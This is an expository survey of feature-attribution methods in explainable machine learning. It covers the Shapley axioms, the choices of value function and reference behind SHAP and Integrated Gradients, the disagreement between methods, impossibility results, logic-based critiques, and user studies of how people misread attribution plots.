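In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg compare explanation methods to statistics such as the mean. The mean reduces a dataset to one number. An explanation method reduces a model, a data distribution and a case to a short list of numbers, which they call a statistic of a function. SHAP and LIME fit this definition, as do a model's error rate, its slope at a point and the usual measures of fairness. Any summary this short leaves out most of the model. Mean income, for example, doesn't show how unequal incomes are. Nobody thinks this makes the mean wrong, but it is a reason to report other statistics beside it.

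Reading a regression coefficient takes a similar skill. A coefficient of 2 for income means the prediction rises by 2 for each extra unit of income if the other inputs stay the same. The reader must know the units and the other inputs, and must not treat the coefficient as the effect of a pay rise in the real world. For a SHAP value, the reader must know the units of the output, the background data and the value function, and that the value is one input's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

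In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence), Freiesleben and König (2023) similarly reject the claim that explanation methods can be wrong. Other researchers had shown how to manipulate methods such as SHAP and LIME to produce any explanation they liked, and some concluded that the methods were unreliable. Freiesleben and König reply that a simple explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out, and that each method correctly describes the aspect of the model it covers. Manipulation may work on SHAP or LIME, but it won't work on every technique all the time.

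Proponents of this view concede that the tricks show how hard explanations are to interpret. They therefore want anyone who proposes a method to explain its purpose, which models it has a clear meaning for, how its settings affect that meaning, and what high, negative and near-zero values mean. Readers of SHAP plots would learn, for example, that a value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

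Freiesleben and König also reject the search for one best technique. A rejected loan applicant who wants to succeed next time can't act on a counterfactual explanation in which they would have to be younger, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination may need exactly that explanation.

Both papers support the view only in part. Freiesleben and König object that many methods test a model on inputs unlike any it has seen. Bordt and colleagues make the more basic objection that a statistic has an interpretation only if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear. Attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are important, yet they give very different answers, so they can't all be making the same idea precise. A defender can reply that "important" covers several ideas, and that each method makes a different, narrower question precise. This reply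 fits Bordt and colleagues' advice to replace broad aims such as trust with specific questions. They also expect explanations such as SHAP to help mainly people trained in data science.

### What the Shapley axioms settle

One way to give a statistic a clear meaning is to list the properties it must have and prove that only one formula has them all. Shapley's 1953 theorem does this with four axioms. The axioms apply to a value function v that is zero when no features are known, so for a model one first subtracts the base value.

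- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v for the full set of features. This is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. As *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out, this lets an analyst explain an ensemble by explaining its component models and combining the results.

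Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof that only the Shapley formula satisfies all four axioms. They start with games whose value is 1 if every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T get zero by the dummy axiom, and the members of T split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the attributions for all other games.

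The two-feature model f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, explained at (1, 1) against the background point (0, 0), illustrates this. Its value function is 2 times the game for x₁ alone, plus the game for x₂ alone, plus the game that requires both features. The last game gives each feature a half, so x₁ gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and x₂ gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, as before.

The axioms and a chosen value function therefore determine the SHAP values uniquely. The axioms don't determine which value function to choose, and this is also true in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem. The uniqueness theorem for models in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) assumes a fixed rule that turns each pattern of present and absent features into an input for the model. A different rule gives a different unique answer. If the background point in the example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₁ has the same value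 whether or not it is known, so its SHAP value drops from 2.5 to 0. The SHAP value of x₂ rises from 1.5 to 2, and both sets of values satisfy all four axioms.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that different ways of applying the Shapley formula to models give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless". That is too strong if the analyst states the value function. As a remedy they propose Baseline Shapley, which has its own uniqueness theorem, so they evidently still think axioms can justify an attribution. Their criticism does apply to anyone who cites the theorem to defend whatever numbers the software produces.

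The axioms are a choice too. *Asymmetric Shapley values* argues that all four together are often too restrictive for explaining models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) accepts that Shapley values match common intuitions about importance in additive models, but contrasts these with a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each gets 0.5. Defenders of SHAP can accept this result, but they then have to teach readers that the comparison with regression coefficients doesn't hold when features interact.

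### Five choices behind every attribution

Sarpong and Commey extend the point about value functions to attribution methods in general. They argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, and they classify the methods by five choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model predicts when a feature is unknown | SHAP |
| Reference | Which case or cases the prediction is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
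| Path | The route from the reference to the explained case | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as close to the case | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the method passes back through a neural network | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation start from a network's output and divide it among the inputs by working backwards, layer by layer. Integrated Gradients moves from a reference x′ to the explained case x in a straight line and adds up the model's slope for each feature on the way:

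IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the model f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ changes. A path from (0, 0) that raises x₁ first and then x₂ also gives 0 and 1, because raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still zero. All three results are correct for the reference and path used.

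Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported failures of attribution methods come from unstated choices, such as whether to measure a local slope or the change from a reference. For example, the model f = 1 − e^(−5x) has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1, so a method based on that slope makes x look almost irrelevant. Yet raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives exactly this value. The slope is the right answer for someone who wants to know about tiny changes near x = 1. They count dependence on the reference as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the one true attribution. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist to make such choices explicit.

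This account works well for slopes and references, but less well for some other failures. Guided backpropagation, a method for image models, changes how a network passes slopes backwards. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment in which its pictures stayed much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Stating the rule warns readers off the method, but they still can't learn much from the picture about what the network has learned. Proofs that no attribution method can have certain desirable properties all at once are a harder problem for the view, because stating assumptions doesn't make that combination possible.

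### When two methods disagree

An obvious objection to this view is that attribution methods can disagree, and two different answers to one question can't both be right. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

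They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network with seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, two methods usually put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. Agreement was much higher in one test on images, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

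Of the 25 interviewees, 24 knew that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. Many still expected the methods to agree on the top features and their order, but methods can disagree even on a linear model. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), the slopes are 3 and 1, which ranks x₁ first, while the SHAP values against a baseline of (0, 0) are 3 and 10, which ranks x₂ first.

The same difference probably explains much of what Krishna and colleagues found among methods based on slopes. On the defendant data, the plain slope agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the slope by the input. Neither of the first two agreed well with either of the others. The methods split by whether they measure a slope or a contribution, as one would expect if the two groups measure different things.

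Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, show that attributions of the same general kind disagree for only two reasons. The methods differ in how they fill in unknown features and in how they divide up interactions. In the earlier example f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, x₁ gets 2 from a method that leaves out the interaction, 3 from one that counts all of it, and 2.5 from SHAP. Herbinger and colleagues prove that such gaps are weighted sums of interactions, so there are no gaps where there are no interactions. Their software looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. In their example, one term of the model is 3x₁x₂, and x₂ is either 1 or −1. Over all cases, the effect of x₁ alone averages to zero. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the term is 3x₁, and the methods agree on it.

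For analysts who find two methods in conflict, Sarpong and Commey offer a four-step protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that signs and the most important feature can change when one model's output is a probability, log-odds or a yes-or-no decision. Take again the background data with average log-odds of 2 and an average probability of 74%, and suppose that the model has only one feature. A case with log-odds of 1.5 has a SHAP value of −0.5 on that scale. Its probability is 82%, so on the probability scale its SHAP value is about +8 percentage points.
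2. Compare the value functions and the references. Different references can make even one method give conflicting results. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with detecting floods in radar images, warns that parts of an image that happen to match a constant reference can get low scores even if they are important.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation. On the defendant data, Krishna and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, and gave the other sampling methods more samples until the results settled. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement there.
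4. Report a real disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

The protocol should also include a check of how each method divides up interactions. The values of 2 and 3 for x₁ above are both exact and share the same output, value function and reference, so an analyst following the protocol would report a real disagreement even though both are correct. The added check can explain why two methods differ, but to choose between them the analyst has to decide what the explanation is for.

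Few practitioners seem to work this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When the explanations conflicted, those who chose one often did so because they thought its method was better in general or because its result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had seen explanations disagree in their own work, seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used some measure of how faithful the explanation was to the model. One participant gave the answer this view recommends, that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline person or the model's behaviour close to the case.

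### What the view commits its holders to

If attributions are sound and reading them is a skill, trained readers should make fewer errors than untrained ones with the same plots. Evidence that they don't could count against the view, as long as its defenders specify the training. Years of practice can't be sufficient training. Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 16 had used explanation methods for more than two years, and many still expected different methods to give the same rankings.

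The view also implies that a trained reader who knows the output, its units, the background data and the value function should be able to tell which conclusions a plot supports, without a better attribution method or an interpretation from the provider. In the earlier example, f(x) = x², the SHAP value is −3 at both x = 1 and x = −1. A trained reader given only the SHAP value and the details above, but not the model's formula, should refuse to say whether raising x would raise the output. If trained readers still gave advice based on the −3, their mistake would be hard to blame on missing assumptions or a lack of training.

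## The view that attributions do not answer the questions people ask

Some critics argue that training people to read attributions correctly doesn't get them the answers they want. People mostly want explanations in order to learn why they got one outcome and not another, or what they could change. But if f(x) = x² and a loan applicant's SHAP value for x is −3, a well-trained reader will decline to say whether the applicant should raise x. If declining is the correct reading, these critics think it is strange to call the training a success. They mostly accept that SHAP values match their formal definition, and their theorems and examples concern what nobody can infer from those values.

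### Why one outcome and not another

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues draw on research into how people explain things to each other. Someone who asks why an event happened usually has an alternative in mind, so the full question is "Why P rather than Q?" A rejected applicant may want to know why the bank approved a colleague with a similar salary. In SHAP, Q is the base value, so SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction. But there may be no case with the average prediction. If a model gives half of all applicants a score of 0 and the other half 1, the base value is 0.5, which no applicant receives.

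A defender of attributions can reply that the analyst can choose a different reference distribution Q. If the background data are approved applicants, the SHAP values explain why this applicant scored lower than those applicants did. Bucur (2025) describes one such method, Watson's "rational Shapley values", which shifts the reference distribution to explain a contrast.

Another objection applies even if the reference is changed. The Shapley formula averages a feature's contribution over every set of other features, while people consider only the few contrasts they care about and tend to prefer necessary causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people cite the temperature as the explanation, because the long wings would still have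 grown if one mutation had been missing, but not at other temperatures.

Suppose a model of this beetle outputs 1 if the temperature is right and at least one mutation is present, and 0 otherwise. The reference is a beetle with neither mutation at the wrong temperature. When the three features are added one at a time, temperature changes the output to 1 in every order except those in which it comes first, so its SHAP value is 2/3, and each mutation gets 1/6. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each. With three possible mutations, all present, temperature would get 3/4. Temperature is equally necessary for all of these beetles, but its share grows with the number of spare mutations. SHAP ranks temperature first for the beetle with two mutations, but the size of the share comes from a rule for dividing credit, which the person asking about the wings didn't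 ask for.

### What to change and what to check

It is even harder to use attributions to advise people on what to change. The x² example showed that the sign of a SHAP value doesn't show which way to move a feature, and Kumar and colleagues give a case where neither way helps. Their model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the base value 0. A person with x = 1 has a SHAP value of 2 but already has the highest score the model can give, which is also 2.

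SHAP values may not tell a rejected applicant what to change, even when the comparison is with a successful applicant instead of the average. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a guarantor. An applicant with neither, compared with an approved one who has both, gets a SHAP value of −0.5 for each feature. Yet getting only a job or only a guarantor would not change the decision. The −0.5 for the job is the average of 0, the effect of lacking a job when there is no guarantor, and −1, the effect of lacking one when there is. Only the 0 is relevant to this applicant, who has no guarantor. Counterfactual explanations and methods for "actionable recourse", which consider only changes the person can make, directly address what the applicant would need to change. Either would show that this applicant needs both a job and a guarantor.

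An attribution whose sign always shows a useful direction would have to be unstable for some models. Suppose an applicant's score is x², the applicant needs a score of at least 1, and they can move x by at most 1. From x = 0.1, only moving up works, because −1 is 1.1 away. From x = −0.1, only moving down works. The attribution must therefore be positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1, so somewhere in between it either jumps or passes through zero. If it jumps, two almost identical applicants get opposite advice. If it is zero, an applicant gets no advice, even though at least one direction works at every point between −0.1 and 0.1. This argument applies to any method of computing the attribution.

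People who build models have other questions, such as whether a feature's data contain an error or whether the model relies on a coincidental pattern in the training data. Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP values can prompt people to investigate these questions but doubt that the values answer any of them. They cite fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition, a check that a seriously flawed model could pass.

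### What an attribution reveals about the model near a case

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves. This includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference value. Completeness, also called efficiency, and linearity are both among Shapley's axioms.

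A model with one feature is enough to see why. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the model predicts 1 at x = 0.5, the case being explained. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the output either rises with a slope of 1 or falls with a slope of −1, so its average over that interval is 1 in both cases. Everywhere else the output is a constant c. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction over the whole range. For either slope, that is 1 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.8c), or 0.8(1 − c).

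| Output away from the case (c) | Attribution if the model rises near 0.5 | Attribution if it falls near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Suppose someone guesses from the attribution whether the model rises or falls near the case. The two models in each row have the same attribution, so whatever rule this person uses, they will say "rises" with the same probability p for both. They are right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. A model that is flat between 0.4 and 0.6 would also get the same attributions, so the person can't tell from them whether small changes in the feature matter.

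"Moderately rich" means, roughly, that the class contains models that behave in either way near the case and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere. If an applicant's income is above average and a linear model gives it a positive SHAP value, the reader can tell that the coefficient for income is positive.

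The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that attributions can't distinguish some pairs of models, but it doesn't show that trained models' outputs rise and fall equally often. If the outputs of nearly all credit models rise with income, a reader who assumes that this one's does will usually be right, with or without the attribution.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) helps to show which models attributions describe well. It considers any complete and linear method that uses a fixed baseline and gives zero to features the model never uses. If the model is smooth, and small changes in the model change the attributions only a little, each attribution is close to the model's slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. The bound on the error grows with the number of features and with how sharply the model curves. Attributions for a nearly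 linear model therefore carry information about its slopes, but the models in the table bend too abruptly for the bound to be useful.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness as too restrictive and build a method that keeps only linearity. In its simplest version, a feature's attribution is the average prediction with that feature held at its value while the others vary evenly over their ranges. This doesn't help the reader in the example above, because with only one feature there is nothing to average over, and the attribution is just the prediction, 1, for all six models.

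Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. In the example, one extra run at x = 0.55 is enough to distinguish the two models, because the rising model outputs 1.05 and the falling one 0.95. The number of runs grows with the number of features and possible changes, but each run measures what the reader wants to know.

### When an explanation is informative

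In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be at all. This is a broader question than how a model behaves near one case. The paper, which came before their work on explanation cards, defines "informative" precisely.

Günther and colleagues represent the reader's background knowledge as a class of possible models, for example all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the prediction for a case rules out every model that predicts something else for it. Learning the explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have produced a different explanation. In their definition, the explanation is informative only if this last step makes the set of remaining models less complex, which takes more than ruling out a few odd models.

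They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can match random labels (the Rademacher complexity). For n cases x₁, …, xₙ drawn at random, with labels σ₁, …, σₙ that are +1 or −1 by coin toss, it is:

Rₙ = the average, over cases and labels, of the highest value that any model f in the set reaches for (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

In a simple example, a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model outputs 1 or −1. If the prediction at x = 0 is known to be 1, two models are possible, because the output at x = 1 could be either value. The complexity for n = 1 is the average score of the model that best matches a random label on a random case, where a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. At x = 1, one of the two models always matches the label, so the score is 1. At x = 0, both models output 1 and match half the time, so the score averages 0. The complexity is therefore 0.5. The reader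 then learns the SHAP value at x = 0, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. This value is 0 for the model that outputs 1 at x = 1 and 1 for the other, so only one model remains. A single model can't adapt to random labels, so the complexity drops to 0, which shows that the explanation was informative.

For a richer class the result is the opposite. Let the feature take any value between 0 and 1, and let the model be a decision tree of any depth with outputs between −1 and 1. The prediction for the case being explained is 1 and the SHAP value is 0.8, so the reader learns that the average prediction is 0.2. Suppose someone draws 1,000 cases and labels them at random. A deep enough tree can put each of these cases on its own step, a millionth wide, and match every label. The steps cover only a thousandth of the range, so the tree's outputs elsewhere can be set to keep the average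 at 0.2. Knowing the SHAP value doesn't reduce the trees' ability to match random labels, so the explanation is uninformative.

The proof for several features is similar. SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained case. A deep tree can make its steps small enough to avoid all those inputs. Günther and colleagues assume exact SHAP values and an honest provider, so better software wouldn't change the result. They also note that several explanations, each of them uninformative, remain uninformative together, so collecting them in a summary plot doesn't help a reader learn about an arbitrarily complex model.

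Assuming that the model is additive doesn't help either if each feature's function can be arbitrarily jagged. In an additive model, a SHAP value gives the exact height of one feature's function at one point, relative to its average. Readers can't infer the height of such a jagged function at nearby points from that value.

SHAP explanations become informative once the reader knows an upper limit on the number of levels in the tree. Such a tree has a limited number of steps, and if it uses them all to match the labels, it has none left to correct the average. Explanations can also be informative if they are guaranteed to change little between nearby cases, as Günther and colleagues prove for slopes. Another option is an explanation that covers a region, such as an "anchor". An anchor is a rule such as "income above 40,000 and debt below 5,000" that describes a box around the case, together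 with the share of cases in the box that get the same decision. The anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if that share is 100%, but not if it is 99%.

It is hard to judge how much this matters for ordinary models. Analysts usually limit the depth and number of their trees, so a class of trees with no limit is an extreme case. On the other hand, "informative" means only that complexity falls, possibly by a negligible amount, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring that amount to future work. Even so, they find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions would be suitable for audits or high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act.

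They also consider the objection that an explanation should give the reasons for one decision, and that nobody should use it to reconstruct the model. They answer that SHAP and similar methods compute an explanation by running the model on many other inputs, so the explanation must narrow down what the model could output for those inputs. This answer is only partly convincing, because in the example with deep trees the reader did learn that the prediction is 0.8 above the average, which is enough for some purposes. The definition does not count this because it counts only knowledge that narrows down the model's outputs for other cases. But readers who ask what would happen if they were older or earned more want that kind of knowledge.

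### Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva come from a branch of computer science that uses logic to prove facts about programs. They have a different idea of what makes a feature matter. A set of a case's features is sufficient for the prediction if the prediction can't change while those features keep their values, however the others vary. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

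*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), the tree predicts 1. Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees this prediction whatever x₂ is, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set. That makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant.

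To compute the SHAP values, take all four possible inputs as equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

| Known features | Inputs still possible | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 0.75 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.25 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If it comes second, it adds 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The average is 0. x₂ adds 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 when it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes second, for an average of 0.25. So x₂ gets all the credit, even though x₁ settles the prediction and x₂ has no effect on it.

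The problem extends beyond one tree. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) set out the test of whether an irrelevant feature can get credit while a relevant one gets none. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value of the four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how such functions are distributed. Létoffé and colleagues add a continuous model with the same fault, so the fault does not depend on jumps in the output. These results do not show how often the problem occurs in trained models.

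Defenders of SHAP can answer that it measures a feature's average contribution and was never meant to measure this kind of relevance. Before these critics published, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues had argued in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) that explanations can have two legitimate targets. Their example is a program that gives a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that contains both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9, and the smallest set of words that produces this score on its own is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very", so "nice" outranks "very" although the program never checked for "nice". This ranking is sensible because without "good" the review would still score 0.7 for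 "nice", while "very" on its own scores 0.

Small sufficient sets can also leave out features that played a part. Camburu and colleagues describe a beer review that praises the appearance and the smell but complains about the taste. In their scoring program, the good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly, so "amazing" and "appearance" are enough to produce the total, and the smallest set omits the rest. The Shapley values for smell and taste aren't zero, so the reader can at least see that they played a part. Camburu and colleagues find sufficient sets by deleting words, which is a weaker test than requiring the prediction to stay the same for all possible values of the other features. But the stricter definition can ignore the size of a feature's effect. If f = x₁ + 0.001x₂ and any change in the output counts, both features are equally relevant.

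*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the argument that the two measures simply differ. It quotes the claim, from an early paper on Shapley explanations, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and presents the counterexamples as a disproof. They disprove that claim only if "influence on the prediction" means influence with the other features at their actual values. The dummy axiom requires a zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any set, and x₂ adds 0.5 when x₁ is unknown. The counterexamples therefore don't contradict the mathematics, but they do show that the everyday reading of the values is wrong. A doctor who sees a value of 0 beside one test result and 0.25 beside another is unlikely to guess that the first alone settled the prediction.

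The critics want to keep Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that Shapley values can stay if SHAP scores are redefined, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes changing only the value function. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues use, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature tree, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} and 0 for {x₂} and the empty set, so the formula now gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. With this value function, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

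The new values are never negative and always add up to 1, so they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. They are also hard to compute, so for complex models the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which doesn't guarantee it. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those from the SHAP package on eleven datasets, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and 0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which overstates the result for the small trees. Because the tools answer different questions, a low score doesn't show that either is wrong.

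### Using a model that people can read

A simpler remedy is to read the model directly, as anyone can with the two-feature tree. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1; otherwise, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), a reader can see that x₁ determined the output, that changing x₂ would have no effect, and that changing x₁ would raise the output to 1.5. The reader could not learn any of this from the SHAP values, which are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

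Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known argument for this remedy in 2019. Günther and colleagues quote her view that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She wants people to stop using them for high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead, such as short lists of rules or point scores with few inputs. An explanation that agreed with a complicated model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must differ from it somewhere. Freiesleben and König would reply that leaving something out isn't the same as being wrong. But a rejected applicant can hardly know whether the omission matters in their case, a problem that a short list of rules avoids because it can be shown in full.

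Replacing a complicated model with a simple, interpretable one is practical only if it doesn't lose too much accuracy. Post-hoc explanations appeal to people because they work for any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get them. Rudin argues that simple models usually lose little accuracy anyway, at least on data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. An organisation can check this on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors. If the simple model does about as well, the case for explaining the complicated one is weak. Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs or recorded speech, because a single pixel or sound sample means too little to be useful in a short rule.

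Additive models are a middle option. They can have many features and curved effects, and the analyst can chart each feature's function. This is consistent with the proof that SHAP can be uninformative for jagged additive models, because a SHAP explanation shows only the height of each function at one value, while the charts show the whole functions. A reader can use the income chart to see how a higher income would change the score.

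The coefficients of an interpretable model still describe only that model's predictions, so a coefficient for advertising can mislead people about what advertising achieves, just as a SHAP value can. People can also misread the charts of an additive model. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants were better at predicting the output of a clear model with few features but worse at noticing when its output was badly wrong. Also, only whoever chooses the model can opt for an interpretable one, and patients, applicants and outside auditors usually have to deal with a model that someone else picked.

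## The view that providers must supply the reading with the explanation

A patient or loan applicant usually can't run the model used to assess them. An applicant who sees a SHAP plot and wonders whether a higher income would have helped can only guess, while the company that made the plot could find out in seconds. On this view, whoever issues an explanation must therefore state which conclusions it supports and which it doesn't, and supply any further results readers need.

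Training can't always replace a reading supplied by the provider. Even an expert can't tell from a SHAP dependence plot alone whether a model's prediction rises with age, because finding out requires further runs of the model. Supporters of this view also accept that people ask questions SHAP values don't answer, but they would keep the values and add to them. Their main evidence comes from studies of what people do when an explanation leaves out what they want to know.

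### What people conclude from easy explanations

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom said they knew nothing or next to nothing about machine-learning algorithms. Participants read explanations from an imaginary home health system that classed people as at high or low risk of a disease. The study used two models simple enough to read directly, a logistic regression with seven features and a decision tree with three, so that any mistake would come from the reader and not from an inaccurate explanation.

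Each participant saw four explanations of one of these models: a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model as a whole, a map of how the prediction for one person changes with two of the features, a counterfactual sentence, and the model itself as an equation or a tree. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only the first statement. For the bar chart, the second statement was that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk, which is impossible to infer because the bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

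| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settles | Correct on the statement it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression. Picking one of the three answers at random would be right 33% of the time, so most participants strongly preferred giving a definite answer to admitting that they couldn't know.

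Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. Their data only partly support this. Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest but did badly on the second statement for both. However, they did about as badly with the model itself, which they found hard, and only the counterfactual led to significantly better answers than the rest. Each explanation also had its own second statement, so some of the differences may come from the wording. Many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so participants may have answered from general knowledge instead of misreading the bars.

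The study gives better evidence that understanding what a chart shows doesn't protect people from reading too much into it. Participants who got more of the first statements right did not do significantly better on the second ones. With the bar chart and with the model itself, those who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't give one. A test covering only what is on the chart would have missed this problem.

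### How readers fill the gaps

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people to find out how people arrive at such answers. The interviewees had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card before. A neural network with six features scored applicants for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time, of the score of 31 given to an applicant called Alex: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, which show how the prediction changes as one feature varies.

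For each explanation, they answered the same four questions: which three features had the biggest impact on the score, whether a given feature contributed positively or negatively, whether the score would go up or down if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation covers all four. The SHAP chart covers the first two, the ICE curves cover the last two, and the counterfactual covers only the last.

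All nine interviewees read the SHAP chart correctly on the first two questions. Four of them then thought the sign and length of a bar showed what a change in the feature would do, and three used the bars to advise Alex. One reasoned that features with negative bars must have low values, so Alex needed to raise them. The interviewees made similar mistakes with the other explanations. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of the ICE curves.

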